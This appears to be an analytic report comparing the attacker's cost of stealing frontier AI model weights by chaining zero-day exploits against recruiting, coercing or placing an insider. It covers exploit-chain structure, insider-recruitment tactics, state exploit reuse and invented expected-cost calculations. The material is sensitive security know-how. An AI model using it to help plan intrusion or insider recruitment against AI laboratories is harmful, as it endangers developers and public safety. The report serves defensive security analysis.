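# Zero-Day Exploit Chains or a Recruited Employee: What Each Would Cost an Attacker After Frontier Model Weights

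## What an attacker pays for on each route

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable systems of its day. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model. An outsider who wants a copy can break into the developer's network remotely, through software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, or work through a person who already has access. The two routes require different staff, take different amounts of time and expose the attacker to different penalties. Comparing only the price of an exploit with the size of a bribe therefore leaves out most of what the attacker pays for.

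### Why a copy of the weights is worth stealing

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) singles out weights among a laboratory's assets because they combine all the expensive parts of development: computing power, training data and researchers' improvements. It cites training costs for two 2023 models, a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run the model. The architecture is the structure the weights fit into, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights. RAND puts the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

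An attacker with a copy of the weights also escapes the developer's supervision. Most customers use a frontier model over the internet, on computers the developer controls, so the developer can monitor requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, observed that when developers publish a model's weights, users can run it on their own or rented machines, which limits anyone's ability to monitor misuse. The same is true of a stolen copy, and the developer cannot take it back. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

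According to a White House memorandum of April 2026, cited by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), entities based mainly in China were running industrial-scale campaigns to distil US frontier models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. Distillation imitates a model without taking its weights, so the campaigns are evidence of foreign demand for these capabilities, not of attempted weight theft.

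*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2024 study, points out that a researcher can give away a valuable technique in a short conversation. Weights can't be passed on that way because those of a frontier model fill terabytes of storage. Whether the attacker uses a hacker or an employee, someone has to move the file out of the building or across the network.

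### Flaws, exploits and chains

A vulnerability is a bug that weakens a system's security, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study of more than 200 exploits, notes that many bugs are harmless and some vulnerabilities are of no practical use to an attacker.

A zero-day is a flaw that the vendor does not know about or has not yet fixed, so even customers who install every update are exposed to it. An n-day is a flaw that is already public, usually with a patch, and still works on machines that have not been updated. N-days are far easier to get and still do damage. The breach of the password manager LastPass began when attackers exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, more than two years after a patch had come out.

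Attackers either find zero-days themselves or buy them. Exploit brokers are companies that buy exploits from researchers and resell them, mostly to governments. Brokers advertise a list price for each type of exploit, and RAND's range of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day is based on prices of this kind. The paid price, meaning the sum documented in a court record, leaked contract or official statement, may be quite different.

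An attacker can seldom get from the open internet to a protected server with one exploit, because each layer on the way runs its own software and grants its own permissions. If a laboratory keeps its weights on a few restricted servers, an attacker might first exploit a flaw in a program that faces the outside world, such as a web browser, to gain limited access to one machine. The operating system isolates that program from the rest of the device, so the attacker may need a second flaw to escape the isolation and a third to gain administrator rights. The attacker still has to get from that machine past the servers' access controls, and then copy terabytes of data without setting off an alarm.

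An exploit chain uses several exploits in sequence because no single one gives the attacker the access they want. Operation Triangulation, a campaign that spied on employees of the security company Kaspersky through their iPhones, used four zero-days. Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, used at least four. RAND asked experts how feasible each technique was and told them to count an attack as successful only if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. Running code on a random company device without useful permissions did not count.

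Some links in the chain can be something other than exploits. In the LastPass case, the intruders used their control of the home computer to record the employee's password, then used it to open the company's sensitive files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect a real campaign to combine several types of attack, in sequence or in parallel, so the remote and human routes are often parts of one operation.

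### Four kinds of human source

A human source is a person with legitimate access who passes information or access to an outside party. If a fraudulent email tricks an employee into typing a password, RAND treats that as social engineering instead, and its cost belongs to the remote route.

To recruit an employee, an attacker has to find, approach and persuade them, with money or by appealing to their convictions. Cuba recruited Ana Montes through her opposition to American policy in Central America, and she then spied from inside US intelligence for well over a decade.

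A volunteer approaches the attacker first. RAND mentions such people only briefly, as employees who already have a grievance or a cause. The attacker saves the cost of finding and persuading someone, but no budget can make a volunteer appear at a chosen laboratory in a chosen year. The attacker must also consider whether the offer is a trap.

Coercion replaces payment with a threat. RAND's catalogue includes accusations that Russia threatened to kill the families of Ukrainian intelligence officers unless the officers spied. RAND notes that the severity of the threat affects both the difficulty of the operation and the risk to whoever runs it. A coerced source may also go to the authorities once the threat weakens.

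A placed source works for the attacker before joining the organisation. RAND lists Marcus Klingberg, the deputy head of Israel's biological research institute who passed information to the Soviet Union, as an example. RAND judges placement much more costly than the alternatives, but more reliable once the candidate has the job. It also notes that many employers hire on similar criteria, so one trained candidate could suit several targets. A state can therefore spread the cost over more than one company.

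However the source arrives, they may not know who is behind the request. RAND stresses that an outsider can lie about their identity and purpose, which makes the source less likely to refuse and limits the damage to the sponsor if the source goes to the authorities.

### The items on the bill

| Cost item | Exploit chain | Human source |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase or development | The broker's price, or the time of researchers who find flaws and write exploits | Payment or another inducement; training, for a placed source |
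| Staff | Researchers and the operators who run the intrusion | Officers who find, assess and manage sources |
| Infrastructure | Test devices, copies of the target's software, servers | Travel, cover and communications |
| Time | Finding flaws, fitting the exploits together, moving through the network | Building a relationship, or waiting for a candidate to gain access |
| Failed attempts | Flaws that the vendor patches first; intrusions that stall | People who refuse, report the approach or change jobs |
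| Discovery | Loss of the exploits and tools; legal and diplomatic penalties | Arrests; legal and diplomatic penalties |

Some of these items have been measured for exploits. RAND's 2017 study, which used data from 2002 to 2016, found that developers took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit after an exploitable flaw had been found. They finished 71 percent of the exploits within a month, and a tenth took more than 90 days. RAND also concluded that most of a zero-day's cost comes from its scarcity and the value of what it can do, rather than from labour.

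An exploit also needs upkeep, because each new version of the target software may break it. Exploits in the 2017 data nevertheless lasted an average of 6.9 years after discovery, though those from outside suppliers averaged only 1.4 years. A buyer may therefore be able to reuse an exploit and has to decide how many operations to spread the expense over. RAND analysts who modelled cyber weapon purchases for the US Marine Corps worked with the same quantities (weapon cost, development time and operational time) and reported problems with the number and quality of public sources on exploit lifespans.

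### Expected cost per success

To put both routes on one scale takes a figure that includes the failures and the risk:

**expected cost per success = (share of fixed costs + cost of the attempt + chance of being caught × loss if caught) ÷ chance of success**

Fixed costs, such as those of a trained staff or a stock of exploits, stay the same however many operations the attacker runs, and each operation carries a share of them. The cost of the attempt is the marginal cost, the money that an attacker who already has staff, tools and infrastructure spends on this target alone. The loss if caught is the monetary value of what the attacker loses through burned exploits, jailed officers and sanctions. It excludes the laboratory's losses. The chance of being caught applies to successful as well as failed attempts, since a laboratory may discover a theft months later.

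The division at the end accounts for failed attempts. If one attempt in five works, the attacker needs five attempts on average and pays the sum in brackets for each one.

A small example with invented numbers shows why the purchase price can be misleading.

| Invented figures | Employee | Exploit chain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fixed costs | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost of the attempt | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
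| Chance of being caught | 30% | 10% |
| Loss if caught | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Chance of success | 20% | 40% |
| **Expected cost per success** | **$4,500,000** | **$3,500,000** |

For the employee, the expected loss from being caught is 30 percent of $2 million, or $600,000. Adding the other two items gives $900,000 per attempt, and dividing by the 0.2 chance of success gives $4.5 million per success. The chain costs $1.4 million per attempt and $3.5 million per success. The employee route therefore costs a fifth as much up front per attempt but $1 million more per success.

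The ranking is sensitive to how much the attacker would lose if caught on the employee route. Halving that loss to $1 million lowers the route's expected cost to $3 million, below that of the chain. The two routes break even at a loss of about $1.33 million. Two attackers facing identical prices could therefore rationally choose different routes if one fears exposure and the other cares little about it.

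The formula assumes that the attacker can try again on the same terms. That is reasonable for a criminal group with many possible victims, but less so for a state that wants one particular model, because a failed attempt may alert the laboratory and make the next less likely to succeed. The formula also counts time only as wages, although delay can reduce the value of the weights. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) describes how the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall once somebody has demonstrated it, so weights that take three years to steal may have lost much of their value. In Sytsma's framework, actors weigh that value against the cost of acquisition, and an attacker has reason to take neither route if both cost more than the weights are worth.

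### Five levels of attacker

Attackers differ enormously in what they can spend. RAND consulted experts and sorted operations into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each level includes operations roughly as capable as the one shown for it in the table, or less capable.

| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
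| OC2 | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades, and state resources |

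RAND gave the levels titles, from "amateur attempts" to "top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions", but these are only examples, and the stated capacity determines the level. A criminal gang with the means of OC4 belongs in OC4. An intelligence service that assigns one person to a target for a few weeks may be operating nearer to OC2. The levels mark thresholds on a continuum, and the round numbers are expert judgement, not averages from observed operations.

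OC3 awkwardly covers both the ten professionals and the insider who acts alone, such as a senior member of the research team. The insider has far less money and hacking skill but considerable access. RAND grouped them because robust defence against either takes comparable investment, even though the specific measures only partly overlap. The grouping therefore doesn't imply that the two attackers face similar costs.

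OC1 to OC3 operations are staffed by information security specialists. Human intelligence officers and specialists in physical operations first appear among the 100 staff of an OC4 operation. A smaller outside group that wants a source inside a laboratory has to acquire human intelligence skills or do without them, whereas an OC4 or OC5 attacker already pays for them as a fixed cost. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so each operation's share of that cost may be small.

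It is unclear whether the budgets have to cover wages. At OC4, $10 million across 100 people for a year is $100,000 each, which salaries alone could use up, leaving little for buying exploits or paying a source. If the state pays its staff separately, most of the $10 million is available for those purchases.

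## Why some say the employee is cheaper and others say the hack is

Steven Bellovin wrote in *By Any Means Possible* that intelligence agencies have long asked only whether a proposed tactic works and what it costs. Security writers, officials and former intelligence officers have given opposite answers when comparing a recruited employee with a remote intrusion. Several of them had something to sell, and they rarely estimated the cost of both.

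### The case for the employee

The trade press makes the boldest claim. Underhill (2025), in *Insiders Become Prime Targets for Cybercriminals*, wrote that paying insiders is "often faster, less costly, and more dependable" than developing or buying zero-days. He was writing about criminals, including ransomware groups. His evidence on the price of an insider is adverts on criminal forums, many offering $3,000 to $15,000 for one-time access to a bank, cryptocurrency exchange or similar business. The adverts show only what criminals offered, not whether anyone took the money or delivered anything. He gave no price for exploits. His outlet, eSecurity Planet, may earn money when readers click on links to its partners.

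Some say the employee is cheaper because a researcher may already have permission to read the weights, whereas a remote attacker may need a chain of exploits just to reach the servers that hold them. One person's cooperation could therefore replace several exploits, along with the specialists who write and maintain them.

Rapid7's *When the Call Comes from Inside* (2025) says valid credentials let an attacker skip login checks and intrusion monitoring, which saves time and lowers the risk of detection. It mentions a Brazilian IT worker arrested for selling credentials, a sale police linked to $100 million in losses at a bank. Rapid7 sells monitoring and simulated attacks, and the post ends by inviting readers to get in touch. Model weights are a harder target than the bank was. RAND noted that most uses of a model don't require the ability to read its full weights freely, so a laboratory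 can restrict that permission to a few people. The case for recruiting an employee is strong for those few and much weaker for other staff.

Money may be only a small part of what it takes to recruit an employee. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 study, said that a competent intelligence service will "build a story that aligns with the person's already existing ideology". He gave the examples of employees who think AI should be open to everyone, who want companies to disclose more about their models, or who want the whole field to slow down. Someone with one of those convictions may come to believe that sharing a file is the right thing to do. Nevo thought that companies misjudge how recruiters work because managers imagine a stranger offering an employee millions to betray everything they value, and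 conclude that their own staff would refuse.

In the invented example used earlier, the employee route costs $4.5 million per success and the exploit chain costs $3.5 million. If employees' convictions made the bribe unnecessary, saving $200,000 per attempt, the employee route would cost $3.5 million, the same as the exploit chain. If their convictions instead made them more likely to agree, raising the chance of success from 20 to 30 percent, the employee route would cost $3 million even with the bribe unchanged. On these figures, a sympathetic employee's greater willingness to agree matters more than the saved bribe.

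Nevo's evidence is mixed. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba because she opposed American policy, fits his account well. He also mentioned two US Navy officers whom prosecutors had recently accused of passing secrets to China. One had pleaded guilty, and payment seemed to him to have been that officer's main motive. According to Stratfor's *Stopping Company Secrets From Walking Out the Front Door* (2017), employees who steal secrets often do it for money, though ego or opposition to the company's activity can also drive them.

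Nevo also argues that no laboratory can vouch for everybody. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights, and the chief executive is 98 percent sure that each one would not steal them. If the employees decide independently, the chance that at least one would steal the weights is about 64 percent (1 − 0.98^50). With ten such employees, it is about 18 percent, which is why Nevo recommends limiting the number of people with access.

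The 98 percent figure is illustrative, and the calculation measures the laboratory's exposure, not the attacker's cost. An attacker who approached one of those 50 people at random would have only a 2 percent chance of finding someone willing, and anyone who refused could report the approach. The employee route becomes cheap if the attacker can tell who is likely to agree, or if an employee volunteers.

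RAND reported that the 32 experts it interviewed for the 2024 study "generally agreed" that insiders are a significant source of risk and that laboratories should put significant effort into reducing it. Fourteen of the experts worked at frontier AI companies and two specialized in insider threats. Their agreement covered all insiders, including those no intelligence service has recruited. Their answers varied widely when RAND asked how feasible human intelligence techniques such as bribery, extortion and placing candidates were for particular attackers, but varied little on conventional hacking.

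Sharing a worry about insiders also doesn't imply a view about price. RAND's feasibility scores combine whether an attacker would accept a technique's costs and risks with the chance that the technique would work, so they can't be used to work out its cost. RAND paid for the study with gifts from its supporters and sells no security products.

Security firms have argued for years that companies should worry about their employees. *The Insider Threat* (2013), from Kroll, which sells investigations of corporate wrongdoing, came out soon after the *New York Times* disclosed a Chinese intrusion and was subtitled "Why Chinese hacking may be the least of corporate worries". In The Register's *Former FBI spy hunter* (2016), Eric O'Neill, who helped expose the double agent Robert Hanssen and had since become a security executive, advised companies to worry more about spies than hackers. But by "hackers"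 he largely meant people who report bugs for a reward, and he thought espionage itself had become increasingly digital, so his advice is weak evidence that spies prefer employees to computers.

### The case for the hack

The Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive (2011), which coordinated US defences against foreign spies, took the opposite view. It published the intelligence community's judgement that cyber tools were already a larger economic espionage threat than traditional methods. It argued that remote collectors run less risk of detection, and that victims struggle to identify them because intruders share tools, use independent hackers as proxies and work through third countries. The office had chosen cyberspace as the focus of that year's assessment.

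The office also described collection in cyberspace as "faster and cheaper", but its example was an insider. Dongfan Chung, an engineer at Rockwell and Boeing, received a 15-year sentence for economic espionage on behalf of China's aviation industry. When he was arrested, he had 250,000 pages of sensitive documents in his house, enough to fill nearly four filing cabinets. The office noted that the same data would now fit on one CD, and that a corrupt employee no longer has to meet anyone to hand it over. Digital copying therefore made using an insider cheaper as well. With frontier weights, size is partly a problem again, since each terabyte would fill more than a thousand CDs.

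Scott Stewart argued in *When Cyber Security Is an Inside Threat* that recruiting an insider takes more effort than a targeted cyberattack and is "more easily detected". He thought a cyberattack could achieve as much at little cost or risk. Stratfor, which sells its analysis by subscription, published the article on 18 February 2016, and Financial Nigeria reprinted it. Stewart supervised terrorism and security analysis at Stratfor and had been a special agent with the US State Department for ten years.

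Stewart gave no figures, and most of his column is a warning about insiders. He made the comparison in a passage about careless employees, and the cheap attack he had in mind is a fraudulent email that fools someone, which requires no zero-day. Stewart and Underhill can both be right, because Underhill compared a bribed employee with an expensive exploit, while Stewart compared one with a cheap email.

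Joyce (2016) gives Stewart's choice of comparison some support. In *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*, Joyce, then chief of Tailored Access Operations, the US National Security Agency's hacking unit, said that many people wrongly imagine states relying on zero-days. Good Morning America quoted him as saying that persistence and focus are enough on large corporate networks, and that other ways in are "easier, less risky, and quite often more productive". The Register (2016) reported that he gave unpatched public flaws as one common example.

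If the intruder in the invented example spent $200,000 instead of $1 million and had the same chance of success, the hack would cost $1.5 million per success, a third of the figure for the employee. But restricted servers that hold model weights may offer fewer easy ways in than the big corporate networks Joyce was describing. Joyce also had reason to play down zero-days, because an agency that hacks foreign networks benefits if its targets think it has few.

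Another argument for the hack is that an exploit for widely used software can be reused against many companies, while a recruited employee usually gives access to one. Nevo described the SolarWinds campaign, which began in 2019. Investigators attribute it to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. The intruders tampered with updates to a network-management product, and 18,000 organisations downloaded a version containing a backdoor. The intruders then installed malware at more than 200 of those organisations.

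Reuse had limits even there. People controlled each of the 200 intrusions by hand, so the attackers spread the cost of getting in across many targets but still had to pay for the work on each one. Reuse also meant that one discovery could expose the other intrusions. The intruders had about 14 months of undetected access, but once the security company FireEye noticed suspicious activity, investigators knew what to look for and found it at other victims.

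Nevo himself is partly in this camp. When Rodriguez asked which kind of attack worried him most, he was reluctant to choose but began with zero-days. He called the software and hardware used for machine learning "shockingly insecure", partly because companies are rushing to market. The firmware of AI chips, the low-level code that runs them, is usually not audited. States can also hold dozens or hundreds of zero-days, and each extra operation costs them less than the full price of the tools. Nevo's warnings about employees and exploits were advice to defenders, who have to deal with both, and he did not say which would be cheaper for an attacker.

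### Being caught

An employee who refuses to help an attacker can report the approach. The ransomware group Medusa offered a BBC journalist a share of a ransom, with a bitcoin deposit up front, in return for access to the BBC's systems. Rapid7 recounts that when persuasion failed, the group bombarded the journalist with login requests. The BBC then made the approach public. Attackers who use a software flaw avoid the risk of being reported by someone they tried to recruit, though the intrusion may still set off an alarm.

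The risk of detection is different once an employee has agreed. In Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds* (2017), the political scientist Scott Sagan described insider betrayal as improbable on any one day but highly probable over time. Nevo said that colleagues usually suspect something, and that much depends on whether they report it. Stewart's "more easily detected" is plausible for the approach to an employee, while Rapid7's lower risk of detection is plausible for the later use of a valid login. An attacker has to get through both stages, so any estimate of the chance of being caught has to include both.

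Hacking remotely is safer for the attacker's own staff than recruiting an employee. According to an article published by AFCEA, a professional association for military and industry communications specialists, cyber espionage avoids "costly on-site human actors" and its practitioners often escape arrest. AFCEA's members include companies that sell technology to the military. The advantage shrinks if the recruiter also stays abroad and leaves the employee to risk arrest.

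### The older argument about spies

Former officers and historians were debating the worth of human spies long before model weights became a target. Lobo Institute's *The Relevance of HUMINT in the Digital Era* draws on academic work to argue that human intelligence often takes years of investment, and that a service cannot expand it in an emergency as quickly as it can expand technical collection. Officers have to learn languages and how to recruit, and persuading someone to betray their country takes time. Biometric checks and the personal information available online have made it harder for officers to work unnoticed in hostile countries.

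CIOL's *In cyber era, human factor keeps spies in work*, written after the FBI uncovered an alleged ring of Russian sleeper agents in the United States, gathers views from both sides. Robert Baer, a former CIA officer, joked that Moscow would have saved money by buying former officers' memoirs on Amazon. Alexander Kouzminov, a former officer of the KGB and its successor, said his section prepared agents to spend 15 to 20 years or more in their target countries. The historian Richard Aldrich estimated that "maybe just three or four agents" in any decade really pay the wages of an intelligence service. If he is right, the few successes have to cover the cost of all the other sources, so the payment to a successful spy greatly understates what that spy cost.

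Aldrich still thought the expense worthwhile, because the right person can report what a government intends to do. The Cipher Brief opinion piece *The Enduring Value of HUMINT in Countering Russia and China* similarly argues that technical collection can reveal what enemies have, but that human sources can best reveal what they think. This defence of spies applies poorly to model weights, because they are a file that a laboratory has. A source at a laboratory is useful to a weight thief far more for their permissions than for their insight into the company's plans.

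Another traditional advantage applies just as poorly to weight theft. Defense One (2026) reported the argument that a dead drop, a hidden place for exchanging material, lets an officer confirm that information came from a particular human source rather than from an AI-generated deception. But someone who has stolen weights can check them by running the model.

Some scholars, however, doubt that hacking is as cheap as its reputation suggests. Lennart Maschmeyer, in a book reviewed in Lawfare, found that cyber operations face the same limits as older methods of subversion and are often less effective. But he studied covert interference in other countries, which has to change something in the target country, whereas a thief only needs to copy the weights.

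Stratfor's *The Danger of Ignoring the Espionage in Cyber Espionage* (2016), published nine months after Stewart's column for the same company, argues that attackers will hack remotely where that works, because it is often far less dangerous than sending officers into a hostile country, "and perhaps quicker". Where it doesn't, they turn to other methods, and recruiting someone with access is "perhaps the most effective tactic". As defences improve, attackers will increasingly see people as the weakest link. On this account, neither route is cheaper in general, and a laboratory that secures its network well pushes attackers towards its staff.

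### Where the two sides part

The two sides disagree, often without saying so, about four quantities.

- **What exploits really cost.** Underhill took it for granted that zero-days are expensive. Joyce thought that attackers can often do without them. The gap between a broker's list price and the price a buyer pays matters here, and so does the number of exploits a laboratory's defences would force an attacker to use.
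- **What a person really costs.** A forum advert gives the price of a login at an ordinary business. It leaves out the recruiter's time and the people who refused, and it may tell us little about what a researcher at an AI laboratory would accept. If Nevo is right about belief, the payment could be the smallest item.
- **What exposure costs.** Those who favour the hack assume that a failed intrusion costs the attacker little and a failed recruitment costs a lot. Criminals who recruit from abroad, and states that shrug off expulsions and sanctions, may not see it that way.
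- **How much access the money buys.** The case for the employee assumes someone who can read and copy the weights, and the case for the hack assumes that an intruder who gets in will reach them. A bribed help-desk worker and a hijacked laptop may both leave the attacker a long way from the weights, and a low price for either then has little bearing on the cost of stealing the model.

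## Why a state's existing hacking programme changes the comparison

A third view, unlike the other two, holds that neither route has a single price. An attacker who already has exploits, hackers or recruiters pays only the marginal cost of adding another target, so a laboratory that is too expensive for a criminal group to rob could be cheap for an intelligence service.

According to RAND's 2024 study, states with large hacking operations routinely build and maintain tools such as browser exploits and use them many times, so one more attack costs them much less than the whole effort from start to finish. The study therefore warns against judging the cost of an attack by one tool, as analysts often do when they note that a Chrome exploit costs $500,000 to buy or develop. It doesn't estimate how much less an additional attack costs, but budgets, data on how long exploits last and leaked contracts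 give a rough idea.

### What states spend

The best-known figure for a state's exploit purchases comes from the US intelligence budget that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. According to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an anonymous compilation of published prices, the National Security Agency had $25.1 million that year for covert purchases of software vulnerabilities. The compilation estimates that this would have bought 100 to 600 exploits at the prices of the time, which were $40,000 to $250,000 each. The $25.1 million would not have covered the agency's own staff or the flaws they found.

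Those other costs are far larger. RAND cites a 2020 budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations at the US Department of Defense, with another $2.6 billion for training. The NSA's purchases in 2013 were less than one percent of that $3.7 billion, although the two figures come from different agencies and years. RAND also cites an allegation that North Korea spends 10 to 20 percent of its military budget on cyber operations, or about $400 million to $800 million. Even a fairly poor country can evidently choose to fund a programme, and once it has one, another target adds little to the cost.

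The newest American figures are larger again. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* (2025) breaks down the request for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, and the trade publication MeriTalk reported the request for fiscal year 2027.

| Part of the request | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | $9.1 billion | $12.1 billion |
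| Cyberspace operations | $5.4 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Cyber Command's share of operations | $2.6 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Research and development | $611.9 million | $633 million |
| **Total** | **$15.1 billion** | **$20.5 billion** |

MeriTalk's *From Golden Dome to Drones* gives 2027 totals of $11.3 billion for cyber activities across the department and about $2.1 billion for Cyber Command. The Cyber Command figure covers only discretionary funding, which may explain part of the difference.

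*Pentagon Cyber Budget Surges to $15B in 2026 Bill* (2025) says that most of the money in these totals supports defence, that offensive operations are generally the smaller part, and that the totals are often mistaken for budgets for breaking into foreign networks. The "cyberspace operations" line also combines offence with other work. The Congressional Research Service lists training and readiness, offensive and defensive operations, the development of new capabilities and "hunt forward" operations, in which American teams look for intruders on partner countries' networks. Details of individual programmes may be classified.

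Offensive and defensive spending are mixed partly for secrecy and partly because attackers and defenders can use the same training range, and a tool that finds flaws helps with both patching and exploiting them. Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026) describes a $138 million request meant to improve intelligence gathering, offence, defence and the foundations that all three share. No one could say exactly how much of such a sum belongs to one intrusion. A state deciding whether to attack one more laboratory doesn't need to know, because it will pay for the range and the tools either way.

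The budgets therefore show that the standing investment is large, but dividing them by a number of operations wouldn't give the cost of each. RAND mentions that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, but nothing public shows how much of any budget went to them.

### How long a stock of exploits lasts

Reuse depends on exploits staying secret. RAND's 2017 study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart is unusual because it uses real records from a private group of exploit developers, called BUSBY in the study. Over half of the flaws in those records were still publicly unknown when the data ended in March 2016.

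RAND estimated how long a subset of 127 exploits survived, with the method medical researchers use for patients. It measured each exploit's life from when the group found the flaw to when outsiders discovered and disclosed it. The average was 6.9 years, but a quarter of the exploits lasted less than about a year and a half, half lasted less than about five years, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half.

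The average is an extrapolation, since many of the exploits were still alive when the study ended. RAND assumed a constant death rate of 0.145 a year, which gives an average life of 1 ÷ 0.145, or 6.9 years. The true average could plausibly be anywhere from 5.4 to 8.8 years. The constant rate also underestimates early deaths, since it implies that about 13.5 percent of exploits die in their first year, when 21 percent actually did.

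RAND found no statistically significant predictor of which exploits last longest among the characteristics it tested, such as the type of flaw or the operating system. A state therefore can't easily pick the durable exploits in advance and has to hold spares.

A chain is more fragile than a single exploit because it breaks when any link does. If four links each die at RAND's rate, independently of one another, the chain's death rate is 4 × 0.145, or 0.58 a year, and it lasts about 1.7 years on average. There is weak evidence of this effect in RAND's data. Exploits that relied on several flaws, grouped with one miscellaneous case, lasted 3.9 years on average, but there were only seven of them and the uncertainty is large. An attacker with spares can replace the broken link and keep using the rest, while one who bought exactly four exploits has to buy another.

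Besides patches, the owner of a stock of exploits has to worry that somebody else may find the same flaw and use it. RAND measured how often outsiders found and disclosed flaws that the group was holding. They typically disclosed under 1 percent of the stock in 90 days and 5.76 percent in a year, and the figure reached 40 percent over the full 14 years. These rates exclude flaws that rivals found and kept secret, so the true overlap is probably higher. They also predate the AI tools that now search for flaws.

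The group replaced dead exploits faster than their lifespans might suggest. Nearly a third of exploits took a week or less to write once the group had a flaw to work with, though the slowest took 955 days. RAND used these times to estimate a minimum labour cost of just under $30,000 per exploit. It assumed an annual salary of $150,000, plus 40 percent for the employer's other costs, and allowed about a month to find a flaw and 22 days to write the exploit.

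That floor leaves out failed searches, test equipment and all other costs. Another team told RAND that each of its researchers delivered about four working exploits a year. At the same salary and overhead, each exploit comes to $52,500. Even that is about a tenth of the $500,000 Chrome example, which is one reason a state with its own researchers can spend far less than an attacker who has to buy exploits.

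### What the next target costs

Reusing an exploit spreads its cost across several targets. If we assume for illustration that operators cost $200,000 per target, the average cost of an attack with the $500,000 exploit is $200,000 plus $500,000 divided by the number of targets.

| Targets | Exploit cost per target | Operators per target | Total per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $200,000 | $700,000 |
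| 5 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| 20 | $25,000 | $200,000 | $225,000 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $200,000 | $205,000 |

Most of the saving from reusing an exploit comes early. By the twentieth target, the exploit accounts for only 11 percent of the cost, so further reuse saves little more. The SolarWinds intruders, who ran each intrusion by hand, were well past twenty targets.

Reuse has a cost because each use may expose the exploit. If the chance of exposure is 10 percent each time, the exploit lasts ten uses on average, and each use in effect costs its owner a tenth of the replacement price. For the $500,000 exploit, that is $50,000. A state might hesitate to risk a rare exploit on a laboratory with good monitoring, even if it has held the exploit for years.

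In the invented example from earlier in this report, the chain cost $1 million per attempt. Suppose that $800,000 of this went on exploits and $200,000 on operators. A state that already owns the exploits, and pays its permanent staff regardless, spends only $200,000 on the attempt. Its expected loss from being caught, including the burned exploits, is $100,000. With a 40 percent chance of success, the total of $300,000 per attempt works out to $750,000 per success, compared with $3.5 million for an attacker who starts from nothing.

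China can obtain flaws by legally requiring people to report them, which no private buyer can do. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Sella Nevo said that under Chinese regulations on "network product security vulnerabilities", any researcher or organisation with a footprint in China must report the flaws it finds to the government and faces severe penalties for telling almost anyone else. He said the government passes the flaws to its offensive hacking units. The regulations, in force since September 2021, are somewhat narrower than he described. They require companies that make network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days, but only encourage other finders to report.

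Either version reduces what the state spends on finding flaws, but its hackers still have to write the exploits. The manufacturer also knows about the flaw and is presumably working on a patch, so they have an uncertain amount of time before it is fixed. RAND's data suggest that this can be enough, since exploit developers often needed only days or weeks to write an exploit. After the patch, the hackers can still use the flaw as an n-day against unpatched systems. Nevo added that a capable attacker in any country could get a similar supply of flaws by breaking into the systems researchers use to report them to companies.

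Documents leaked in 2024 from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, show what the state pays for outside help. According to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*, i-Soon charged $10,000 to $75,000 to compromise an email inbox, and one contract for Vietnam's economy ministry was worth $55,000. The paper lists these as court-confirmed sales, but they come from the leaked documents.

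The i-Soon contracts are the closest thing in public to a price per target, and their prices are far below that of a single expensive zero-day. A contractor that charges $55,000 for a ministry must be spreading the cost of its staff and tools over many customers, using cheap methods, or both. A frontier laboratory that takes security seriously should be harder to break into than an inbox, and copying terabytes of weights from a restricted server is a different task from reading email. The i-Soon prices are therefore better evidence of how cheaply a state can get a first foothold than of what stealing a model would cost.

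### Hackers cost more than their exploits

In *No Shortcuts* (2022), a book on why states struggle to build military cyber forces, the political scientist Max Smeets divides what a force needs into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. He argues that people matter most and that commentators pay too much attention to zero-days. A state that buys many exploits gains very little from them without operators, developers, managers and a supporting legal and bureaucratic structure.

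RAND's 2017 data support him on the value of people. In a chart of 21 researchers in the group, three account for 92 of the 204 exploits, or 45 percent. RAND warns that the records are incomplete and that the early researchers may have found the easy flaws. The study also reports that success in the field often depends on the operator's experience and training, because a real network seldom behaves like the lab where the developer tested the exploit.

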